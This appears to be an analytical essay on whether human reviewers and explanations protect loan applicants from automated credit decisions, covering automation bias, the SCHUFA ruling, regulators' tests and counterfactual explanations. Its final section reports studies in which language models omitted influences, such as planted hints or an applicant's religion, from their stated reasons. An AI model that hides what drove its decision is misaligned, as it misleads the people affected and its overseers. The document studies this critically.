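The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's crowdwork site, where people earn more by working fast, and gave them tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. Two used experts but gave them unfamiliar tasks. Three studied experts doing something close to their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias were also of this kind. The groups that found bias add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the counts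 are slightly off, but there was clearly less evidence of bias among experts doing familiar work.

Loan officers may do better than crowdworkers because they are experts at their own work, but expertise doesn't fully protect against an AI's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

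The evidence on time is mostly indirect. The annotation experiment shows that people correct fewer errors when correction takes more effort, and *Trusting the Tool* cites a review of medical software that also found that the effort of checking matters. Making a check easier may therefore help more than allowing more time for it. The officer may need more than fifteen minutes if she has to telephone another lender about a closed loan, but two could be plenty if the repayment history is on her screen.

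Training helps only partly. Green reports that automation bias persisted in older studies even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people with cases known to be wrong, which gives them practice at finding errors. The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar, requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reports that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness is unlikely to do much where training and instructions have not removed the bias.

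Reviewers' good habits may also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A bank that tests its officers only in the first month can't assume they will behave the same way a year later.

Independent information is more promising. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both report that people rely less on a machine if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. The officer could assess the application before she sees the score. But if she works from the same file, she will calculate the same ratio of 30%, so only a source outside the file can protect her from a false input. Alfrink and colleagues similarly say that a person at the end of the chain may not be a sufficient safeguard if she has no information beyond what the system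 gave her.

Human reviewers need the authority to overrule a tool, but having it doesn't improve their judgment. American judges are free to ignore risk scores. Green reports that they often did so to detain people the tool had recommended for release, and that they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Staff can also have formal authority to overrule a recommendation but little freedom to use it. Züger and colleagues think that bonuses and fear of punishment for individual mistakes can affect whether staff depart from a recommendation. If an officer reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, everyone will know, whereas a wrongful refusal usually stays hidden. To correct this imbalance, the bank would have to count the errors she misses against her as well as the bad loans, and planting test cases is one of the few ways to count those errors.

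### From observer to approver

The protection the bank adds by moving its refusals from Level 5 to Level 4 depends on how many wrong refusals the officer catches and how many correct ones she reverses. The figures here are again invented. If she catches 40% of the bank's 15 wrong refusals each month, she helps six people and spends 12.5 hours of work for each. If she catches only 10%, she spends 50 hours for each person helped, and 13 or 14 of the 15 still get the wrong letter.

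The loan officer can also make new mistakes. If she reverses just 2% of the 285 correct refusals, she approves about six people who are unlikely to repay. Because she caught six errors, overall accuracy stays about the same. The two kinds of mistake harm different people, and a bank may reasonably accept a few bad loans to treat applicants fairly. But it can't assume that its decisions improve just because an officer reviews them. An officer who may reverse a refusal only after finding a false or missing fact would make fewer of these new mistakes than one who follows her instincts.

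An approval step is most useful when the officer can get information that the system can't, as with the severance payment. If she sees only the system's own data and an approval button, the bank would probably do better to use her 75 hours a month for reviewing applicants' debts with them before scoring, or for answering objections.

A weak approval step can leave the applicant worse off than no approval step. EU and UK law give her a specific right to have a person reconsider an automated decision. If the officer's quick look passes the legal test for human involvement, she loses that right, even though her file still lists a loan she has repaid.

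## When a human's part in a decision counts

Suppose the scoring system proposes the €8,000 refusal and an officer signs it. If her signature alone counts as human involvement, any bank can avoid the rules on automated decisions by paying someone to click "confirm". But if the standard is so strict that almost nothing she does counts, the rules will also restrict ordinary decision support, even when an officer studies a file for half an hour and happens to agree with the score.

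The EU's prohibition and the UK's safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so both depend on when a human's part in a decision counts. This question matters less to people whose test is whether customers get specific reasons, since US lenders must also give reasons when a human refuses credit. Critics of the human in the loop expect many decisions with a human approval step to still count as solely automated under any sensible definition.

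### The *SCHUFA* judgment

Europe's leading case on the question began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

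OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (*SCHUFA*), decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On whether a score significantly affects people, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loans to consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases".

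The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score had been only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of its logic, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The lender might have owed her one, but lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores, so she could have been left without an explanation from either firm.

The judgment depends heavily on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of their practice. In another case, an agency could try to prove that lenders treat its score as one factor among several. The Court did not say how often refusals must follow low scores before a lender "draws strongly" on them. Its finding also covered only low scores. A lender may refuse nearly everyone with a low score but still look closely at people with a high one, so the same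 scoring system could produce decisions for some applicants and only evidence for others.

It is less clear how the judgment applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The gap doesn't arise there, because the bank has both the score and the method. Still, it would be odd if a score that determines the refusal counted as a decision when an agency produced it but not when the bank did.

### What changed for agencies and lenders

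Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate scores for others. An agency whose customers rely strongly on its scores must now qualify for one of the article's three exceptions. To use the explicit consent exception, it would have to collect consent through the lender, because it rarely deals with applicants directly. It could also argue that its score is necessary for the loan contract, since the article mentions a contract with "a data controller" and the lender is one.

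SCHUFA's scoring could also be lawful if a national law authorised it. Paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act sets conditions for using credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough, because the paragraph regulates how scores are used and not how they are produced. The CJEU sent that question back to Wiesbaden, as Michalsons notes. The CJEU added that if the paragraph is incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA has been acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition. A national law also cannot authorise scoring that ignores the GDPR's basic principles, which include keeping data accurate.

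The Austrian cases described earlier show that the rule also affects agencies whose customers aren't lenders, since a phone operator and an energy supplier had used the scores.

A lender can respond to *SCHUFA* by ensuring that an exception covers the score, or by relying on the score less. A contract clause saying the lender decides freely would probably not help. According to National Law Review's *CJEU decides use automatically generated scoring values*, it is enough that the score makes a person ineligible in practice. The legality of an agency's scoring therefore depends partly on what other firms do with it. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would need the firms that use its scores to report regularly how many people with low scores they accept.

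### One reviewer under three tests

Regulators have also tried to define meaningful human involvement directly. A reviewer who sees only the score and confirms 60 refusals an hour would get through the bank's 300 monthly refusals in five hours, while an officer who spends 15 minutes on each would need 75 hours.

In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions that require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

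The ICO's 2026 draft guidance for the UK requires a human to be actively involved in the decision. Inside Privacy reports that the draft contains an open-ended list of criteria, including that the reviewer should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Under the draft, designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions, because the design comes before any real case. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome before it is applied.

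California's test, described earlier, looks for a person who can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the result.

| Test | The reviewer sees only the score | She can open the full file but keeps the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| European guidelines, 2018 | Fails, because she cannot consider the debts or income behind the score | Probably fails, because a minute is too short to consider a file |
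| ICO draft, 2026 | Almost certainly fails, because she has no means of recognising a wrong score | Probably fails unless she actually uses the file |
| California's regulations | Fails, because she analyses nothing except the output | Doubtful, and depends on whether a one-minute look is an analysis |

A reviewer who sees only the score fails all three tests. It is less clear whether a reviewer who opens the file but spends little time on it would pass, because none of the tests sets a minimum time. California's test is the easiest to turn into a checklist. A bank could train its reviewers, give them access to the file and write "may change the result" into their job descriptions, then argue that it has met every condition. The ICO's open-ended list makes that harder, but it also leaves an honest bank less sure when it has done enough.

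A similar problem arises when a reviewer formally has the authority to reverse a decision, but her manager questions every reversal and never questions a confirmation. Kingsley Napley reports the ICO's view that a decision remains automated if the person cannot genuinely influence it. That could cover this reviewer's case, but the applicant would need evidence of how the manager behaves.

Some firms may struggle to find competent reviewers. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. A reviewer at such a firm is unlikely to understand the system's logic and limitations better than the firm does.

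The tests can also be applied too broadly. An officer who reads each file for 15 minutes and agrees with 19 of every 20 proposed refusals passes all three tests, which concern how she works. But a lawyer could cite *SCHUFA* to argue that the bank draws strongly on the score, since a refusal nearly always follows a low score. It makes more sense to ask whether the score *causes* the refusals. If agreement alone were enough to show strong reliance, a bank that improved its scorecard would make its officers look less involved, because they would have fewer errors to correct.

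### When software decides who reaches a person

The tests work only if it is clear which step is the decision. In many processes, software screens out some customers before a person reviews any cases. Suppose 1,000 people use the bank's online eligibility check. The software turns away 200 of them for having too much debt, and an officer spends 20 minutes on each of the other 800. Anyone who inspects the officer's work will find careful human decisions, but the woman with the repaid loan may be among the 200 whose cases nobody at the bank has looked at.

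Binns and Veale argue in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that in multi-step decisions, an early automated step can rule out outcomes that a human could otherwise have chosen later, and that it is often unclear which step is the decision. Looking only at the final step can therefore miss an earlier one that limited the outcome.

Software can effectively reject people just by ranking them. If it ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the first 50, the other 450 remain formally under consideration. The recruiter could read their applications too, but she has no reason to.

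The ICO warns that a firm which misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. One of its examples is a hospital whose system sorts incoming patients by urgency. If nobody plays a meaningful part in the sorting, the ICO treats the triage as an automated decision, presumably even if a doctor eventually sees each patient. In another example, an insurer sets drivers' premiums by inferring from their social media posts how safely they drive. An employee who later sells the policy has played no part in setting the price.

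A filter can also affect some people more than others. One applicant whom the bank turns away may get the same loan elsewhere, while another has no alternative, and the bank can't easily tell them apart in advance. Inside Privacy reports that in cases like this the ICO encourages firms to give everyone the safeguards unless they are confident that they can identify the people who are seriously affected.

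The bank could have an officer check everyone the filter turns away, or accept that the filter makes automated decisions and follow the rules for them. Either way, it should find out how many of the rejected applicants its officers would approve. Officers could review a random 20 of the 200 people turned away each month, which would take less than seven hours. If they approved six, the filter would probably be turning away about 60 people a month whom officers would accept.

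### How firms classify their own systems

Firms are usually the first to judge whether their decisions are automated, and they have a reason to conclude that they are not. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 findings from more than 30 employers, suggests that many judge wrongly. Most of the employers had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

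Early filtering probably explains much of the mistake. According to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*, employers most often used automation to sift candidates at the start. Browne Jacobson observes that many will have assumed they were covered because a recruiter reviewed the shortlist at some point. The ICO tells employers to involve people consistently for all candidates within a stage. If a recruiter reads some applications and leaves the rest to the software, only some candidates get a human decision.

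The employers volunteered to take part, and the ICO says it did not carry out an audit. The findings show that firms can misclassify their systems in good faith. They don't establish how often this happens or whether lenders make the same mistake, although a bank with an eligibility filter could easily do so.

The ICO's findings also cast doubt on official statistics. The ICO's draft impact assessment reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. But the recruitment report, from the same month, found that employers often used such labels wrongly. The assessment also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations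 using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, but those answers don't show whether the checks could change anything.

In the 2024 survey of 118 financial firms, 55% of AI uses had some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, as mentioned earlier. Of the 55%, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions itself but was designed for human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. The survey counted any degree of automation, and many of the uses, such as cybersecurity, need not involve significant decisions about customers, so the 55% does not measure the share of AI uses that make solely automated decisions in the legal sense.

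The Bank of England and the FCA published a newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, and 105 answered the detailed questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for AI agents:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
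| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The 2% figure matches the one from 2024, which doesn't show that autonomy is unchanged, because the new figure counts firms with broadly autonomous agents (about two of the 105) and the older one counts AI uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions that the respondents and questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

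A count of firms can also understate how many customers are affected. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten largest users had 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. One of these ten users could decide more cases than dozens of small lenders combined.

Firms remain cautious about using agents for the decisions that matter most to customers. No more than 9% of those surveyed used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for tasks such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments. But these figures would not include a conventional scorecard that refuses loans, because it isn't an agent. The survey's categories also describe how much freedom an agent has, not whether a person takes part in each decision. An agent that refuses everyone who scores below 500 could count as acting "within set rules"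 even though no officer sees the refusals.

### Records that would settle a dispute

If a bank says its officer made the decision and the customer says the system did, the bank's records should show what the officer did with the application. The bank would need to log what she could see, which documents she opened, how long she took, and what she changed and why.

Suppose the bank points out that its reviewer reversed 12 of last month's 300 proposed refusals, an override rate of 4%. The logs show that she opened the file in only 20 cases, spent about 14 minutes on each, and made all 12 reversals among them. She confirmed the other 280 refusals in less than a minute each. The override rate is accurate, but it is evidence of review only in the 20 cases she opened. An applicant's rights depend on how the bank handled their own case, so a court should ask whether the reviewer opened that applicant's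 file.

To find out how strongly a lender draws on a score, one could compare people on either side of the pass mark:

J = (share approved just above the mark) − (share approved just below it).

Suppose the bank approves 38 of 40 applicants who score between 500 and 504, and 1 of 40 who score between 495 and 499. Then J is 95% − 2.5%, or 92.5 percentage points. The two groups are almost equally likely to repay, so the pass mark must explain most of the difference. If the bank instead approved 26 of the higher group and 22 of the lower, J would be only 10 points, and most of these decisions would depend on something other than the pass mark.

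Lenders already have the data for this comparison, and an agency in SCHUFA's position could ask for it. But J covers only borderline applicants, and it would also be low if officers reversed refusals at random. Planted errors can show whether they reverse the right ones. Experiments on automation bias also give good reason to suspect that officers defer to the score, so the bank could hide it from them in a random sample of cases. If they still refused nearly all the applicants with failing scores, for reasons they could state, their usual agreement with the score would look less like deference.

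Many firms may not have such records. The FCA reviewed firms' use of AI in October 2026 and asked for meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found gaps in auditability and documentation at some firms. In the EU, missing records should count against the bank. The CJEU pointed out in *SCHUFA* that a firm must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, which include lawful processing. A customer cannot see the officer's screen or time log, so it would make little sense to expect the customer to prove that nobody had read the file.

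## Whether explanations give customers enough to challenge a decision

A customer can't see the bank's logs, so she usually has to base her challenge on what the bank tells her. An explanation can be accurate and still give her nothing to dispute, as a small scorecard shows.

### Three ways to reach the pass mark

Suppose the bank uses this formula, which is invented and simpler than the scorecard behind the sample letters:

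score = 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio + 5 × years in the job

Income is in thousands of euros a year and the debt ratio is in percentage points. The woman who applied for €8,000 earns €32,000, has been in her job for two years and has a recorded debt ratio of 30%. Her score is 500 + 64 − 90 + 10 = 484, which is 16 points short of the pass mark of 500. If only one figure changed, she could make up the difference in three ways:

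- Each extra €1,000 of income adds 2 points, so she would need 16 ÷ 2 = 8 thousand more, or an income of €40,000.
- Each percentage point off her debt ratio adds 3 points, so the ratio would have to fall by 16 ÷ 3, or about 5.3. In whole points, she would need 24%.
- Each year in the job adds 5 points, so she would need 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 more years. In whole years, that means six in total.

She doesn't need any of these changes, because the bank has her debt ratio wrong. With the true figure of 22%, her score is 500 + 64 − 66 + 10 = 508, and she passes.

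The bank could truthfully write that it would have approved her had she earned €8,000 more, but she would probably conclude that her income is too low. If it writes that a debt ratio of 24% would have been enough, she can discover the mistake, but only if she calculates her own ratio instead of trusting the bank's. The bank helps her most by writing that it recorded a ratio of 30% and listing the loans it counted. The list explains nothing about how the model works, but it lets her see straight away that one of the loans is closed.

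### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and these became the standard way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. In the paper's definition, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables (v₁, v₂ and so on) that led the system to return score p, and the values (v₁′, v₂′ and so on) that would have led it to return p′ if all other variables had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

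In symbols, let x be the applicant's file, f the bank's decision rule and d a measure of the distance between two files. The ideal counterfactual is the file x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve.

The bank has to choose d, and its choice can determine whether the applicant finds the error. Changes of €8,000, six percentage points and four years have no common unit. One solution is to divide each change by the range of that feature among all applicants. If debt ratios range over 60 percentage points and time in the job over 30 years, the change in debt ratio becomes 6 ÷ 60 = 0.10 and the change in time in the job becomes 4 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.13.

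If the incomes in the bank's data span €100,000, the €8,000 change in income has a size of 0.08. The program then picks income, and the letter does not reveal the mistake. If they span €50,000, the same change has a size of 0.16, and the program picks the debt ratio. A few very rich applicants could therefore widen the range enough to keep her from learning that her file is wrong.

Assuming that everything else stays the same can also mislead her. Her debt ratio depends on her income, so if she earned €40,000 and her repayments didn't change, a ratio of 30% would fall to 24% and her score would be 518. An income of €36,000 would be enough, since it would lower the ratio to about 26.7% and raise the score to 502. Even if the 30% were correct, she would need to earn only €4,000 more, not the €8,000 stated in the letter. Huang and Grote report this as a common criticism of counterfactuals used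 as advice.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They suggest that firms give several different counterfactuals and calculate linked changes together. If the bank had sent the applicant all three single changes, she would at least have learned that her debt ratio mattered.

### How feature attribution works

While a counterfactual describes a different application that would have passed, a feature attribution divides the actual result among the features that produced it. With a scorecard, the bank calculates each feature's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value, such as the average applicant's. Suppose the average applicant earns €36,000, has a debt ratio of 23% and has been in the same job for four years, which gives a score of 523. The woman's score is 39 points lower.

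| Feature | Her value on file | Effect of one unit more | Contribution to the 39-point gap | Single change that reaches 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000s) | 32 | +2 | −8 | 8 more |
| Debt ratio (%) | 30 | −3 | −21 | 6 less |
| Years in the job | 2 | +5 | −10 | 4 more |

Three analysts can give different but correct explanations of the same refusal because they are answering different questions. One who looks for the feature with the largest effect per unit will name years in the job. One who compares the applicant with the average applicant will name the debt ratio. One who looks for the nearest counterfactual will name income, if incomes range over €100,000. Each answer also depends on a choice that the applicant never sees, which is the unit in the first case, the reference point in the second and the distance measure in the third.

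A complicated model has no list of weights to read, so analysts have to estimate them. A widely used method called LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each weight w shows the direction and strength of a feature's effect on the result for files close to hers. LIME would recover the weights 2, −3 and 5 from the bank's scorecard.

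When a model isn't a simple sum, LIME's explanation depends on how much the altered copies of an application differ from the original. For example, a model might add 20 points for any debt ratio below 25% and otherwise ignore the ratio. If all the copies have ratios between 27% and 33%, LIME gives the debt ratio a weight of zero, but a search for counterfactuals would find that a ratio of 24% changes the outcome. A letter based on LIME would tell the applicant that her debts made no difference, while a letter based on the counterfactual would tell her that they could have decided the case.

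An attribution doesn't show how much would have had to change for her to pass, and a counterfactual doesn't show what else counted against her. She can't use either one to check whether her ratio really is 30%.

### Proof of an error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations don't give a customer enough grounds to overturn a decision, even when she interprets them well. They start from an idea they credit to Selbst and Barocas, that people can find a model's mistakes by comparing its explanations with their own sense of how lending should work. For example, a customer may think that nearly identical applicants should get the same answer, that a higher income shouldn't count against anyone, or that certain facts should be enough for approval.

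If she is right about this and the explanation shows that the model behaves differently, she has proved only that the model is wrong about someone similar to her, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. In a simplified version of one of their constructed cases, a bank lends to people whose probability of repaying is above 50%, but its faulty model doubles every probability below that level. An applicant with a true probability of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the bank refuses him. Someone with 26% would get an estimate of 52% and a loan. The applicant can show that the bank would approve a person almost exactly like him. That approval would be an error, but his own refusal was correct because his true probability of repaying is below 50%.

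They also trained a model on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money helped her. This is absurd, but it doesn't prove that she would have repaid the loan. The model was also deliberately overfitted and classified about 68% of the test cases correctly. Since 700 of the 1,000 people in the data were good risks, a bank that approved everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example shows a kind of error that an explanation can reveal, but not how often a real lender's model makes it.

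Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the customer has enough evidence to start a review, even if she doesn't have enough to overturn the decision. An absurd result in a case close to her own is therefore useful, because it gives the bank a good reason to review her file. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the evidence a customer needs depends on how her bank handles appeals. She may need only enough to prompt a review if the bank has a competent appeals desk, but much more if it demands proof.

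### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote examine three reasons why a decision might be wrong, and counterfactual explanations are most useful when the reason is discrimination. A rejected job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he were white has a strong case on that basis alone. But a program that looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision may instead show that he needed one more year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change.

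To rule out discrimination, a firm would have to test combinations of characteristics such as race and sex, as well as each one alone. A rejected applicant might still have been rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. With n such characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

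A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In one example, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual explanation attributes this to his being vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation gives him enough to object, but only if he knows how his diet and his condition affect iron levels and that low iron can cause fatigue.

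Huang and Grote's last case is almost identical to the repaid loan. Aisha is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would help her, but clerical errors are more or less random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick it. They conclude that the bank should ask customers to confirm their records, much like the checkpoint described earlier. For an ordinary lender, this is probably the most useful recommendation in either paper.

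A firm may also have reasons to choose an unhelpful counterfactual. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking" for choosing whichever true explanations suit the firm. For example, if a bank always mentioned income, customers whose debts were recorded incorrectly would rarely challenge its decisions, even though the explanations were true.

### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently. Suppose the bank's analysts had two candidate scorecards, both with a pass mark of 500:

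- Scorecard A: 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio + 5 × years in the job
- Scorecard B: 500 + 3 × income − 4 × debt ratio + 2 × years in the job

Suppose a bank has two credit scorecards, A and B. Each gets 900 of 1,000 past borrowers right, but some of their mistakes are about different people. The bank has no evidence that either is better and picks A. Then a man applies who earns €45,000, has a debt ratio of 33% and has just started a new job. His file is accurate. Scorecard A gives him 491 points and refuses him, but B would have given him 503 and approved him. The bank refused him because it picked A, when it could just as reasonably have picked B.

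Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a measure. The bank trains a set of models by the same process, varying only choices that its data and expertise don't settle, such as the random numbers that start the training. It then runs the applicant's file through all of them and calculates

θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse).

If six of ten models refuse the man and four approve him, θ is 0.4. At least four of the ten models are wrong whichever decision is correct, so a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about him. This assumes that his data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer one model. Freiesleben and colleagues want firms to tell customers how divided the models are, and to choose the set without looking at the customer's file so nobody can pick models that happen to agree.

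The measure doesn't show which side is wrong. If the man is a bad risk, the four models that approve him are wrong and the refusal was right. A high θ is therefore a better reason to have an officer review his case than to give him the loan. A bank might welcome such reviews, because they would direct officers to the cases where the model's answer is least reliable.

It would not help the woman with the repaid loan, because all the models use the same false ratio. Scorecard B gives her 480 points on that recorded ratio, so both scorecards refuse her and θ is zero. With the true ratio, A would give her 508 points and B 512.

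### Correct values, test queries and new facts

Freiesleben and colleagues propose two other kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision: relevant facts the model never considered, and false values whose correction would reverse the result. A bank could dismiss such a correction only by questioning the model it relies on.

The loan applicant can't tell from the recorded values alone whether the error mattered. If her true debt ratio were 27%, the file would still be wrong, but her correct score would be 493 and the bank would refuse her anyway. Both papers therefore recommend letting customers test a limited number of alternative inputs. The loan applicant would enter 22% and learn that she would have passed. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination could test the features he thinks were responsible, instead of relying on the firm to pick the right one.

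The limit on queries matters because a few answers can reveal a simple model completely. The applicant knows her file scores 484. If she changes one value in her file at a time, trying an income of 33, a ratio of 29 and three years in the job, the bank returns 486, 487 and 489. The differences from 484 are the weights 2, 3 and 5, which give her the whole formula. A bank can protect itself by answering only "pass" or "fail", which is all she needs to know about 22%. It could also restrict queries to values the customer can document.

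Many people wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them with a patient who knows everything about his own life but not which part of it is causing his headaches. Like Vredenburgh, they propose expert help, in their case from case workers who know the model and earlier disputes and can suggest queries. This would be expensive, and they don't settle who should pay. Expert help makes most sense for subtle problems such as indirect discrimination. A customer doesn't need it to know what to test if she can see a closed loan on a list.

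Sometimes every value in the file is correct but something important is missing, as it was for the man in the German interviews whose severance payment would support him until his pension began. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if considering it would reverse the decision. They prove that using more features can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the bank makes the best possible prediction both with and without the extra features.

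Real reviewers don't meet that condition. The bank usually has no model that shows how a severance payment affects the chance of repayment, so the man has to argue that the payment matters and an officer has to judge his argument. Customers will also tend to send only facts in their favour. The proof supports letting people submit new facts, but it doesn't show that reviewers will weigh them well. Freiesleben and colleagues think new facts deserve most attention where the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is very uncertain. A bank could at least use this to decide which cases its reviewers should focus on.

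### When a language model gives the reasons

A lender could use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only to turn a scorecard's stored points into readable sentences. A program can then check every figure in the letter to the customer against the record. The risk of a wrong explanation is much greater if the language model also makes the decision, because the model generates the explanation as new text, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that affected the result.

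Researchers measure this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, acknowledged the hint.

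Across 10,276 such switches, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, so about three times in ten they left out a factor that had changed their answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models weren't reliably more open. The models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints about how they had supposedly answered before, but 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key.

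These rates depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same answers raised the overall figure to 82.6%. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues, in a similar test in 2025, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is higher, at 74.8%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or his definition of acknowledgement was broader. Omissions were common in these studies, but the results don't provide a rate that a lender could apply to its own system.

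A customer would normally see only the final answer, where the results are worse. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. This is partly because the prompt asked the models to pick one option, not to explain what had influenced the choice. Still, a bank that generated letters this way could have the real reason in its log but leave it out of the letter.

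In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to act as loan officers and decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They created two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and compared the decisions. They reported an influence only if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

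Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the two versions of an application got different decisions. In one pair, it rejected the first version on the grounds of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the second on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

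The rejected applicant in that pair would have received a specific, readable and apparently sensible reason, with a correct debt ratio. She could have checked every figure in the letter without learning that a sentence about religion had changed the decision. The effect is small on average, and the applications were synthetic, but a customer could not detect it from her own letter, because finding it requires running many altered applications through the model.

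*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes a more favourable view of stated reasons. It argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that checks based on wording can mislead, since a model may also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Its experiments use small and medium-sized models. The paper fairly criticises treating every omission as a false account, but its argument is less help to a refused customer. She needs to know what would have changed the decision, and an account that describes the other steps accurately can still leave that out.

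Language models are also poor at producing counterfactuals for their own predictions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. Each model then had to describe a change that would have reversed its prediction, and the researchers tested that change by asking again in a new conversation.

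On the income task, about 97% of the changes worked, but they were often much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the changes worked. A model asked how to turn a cheap house into an expensive one often chose the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms and bathrooms.

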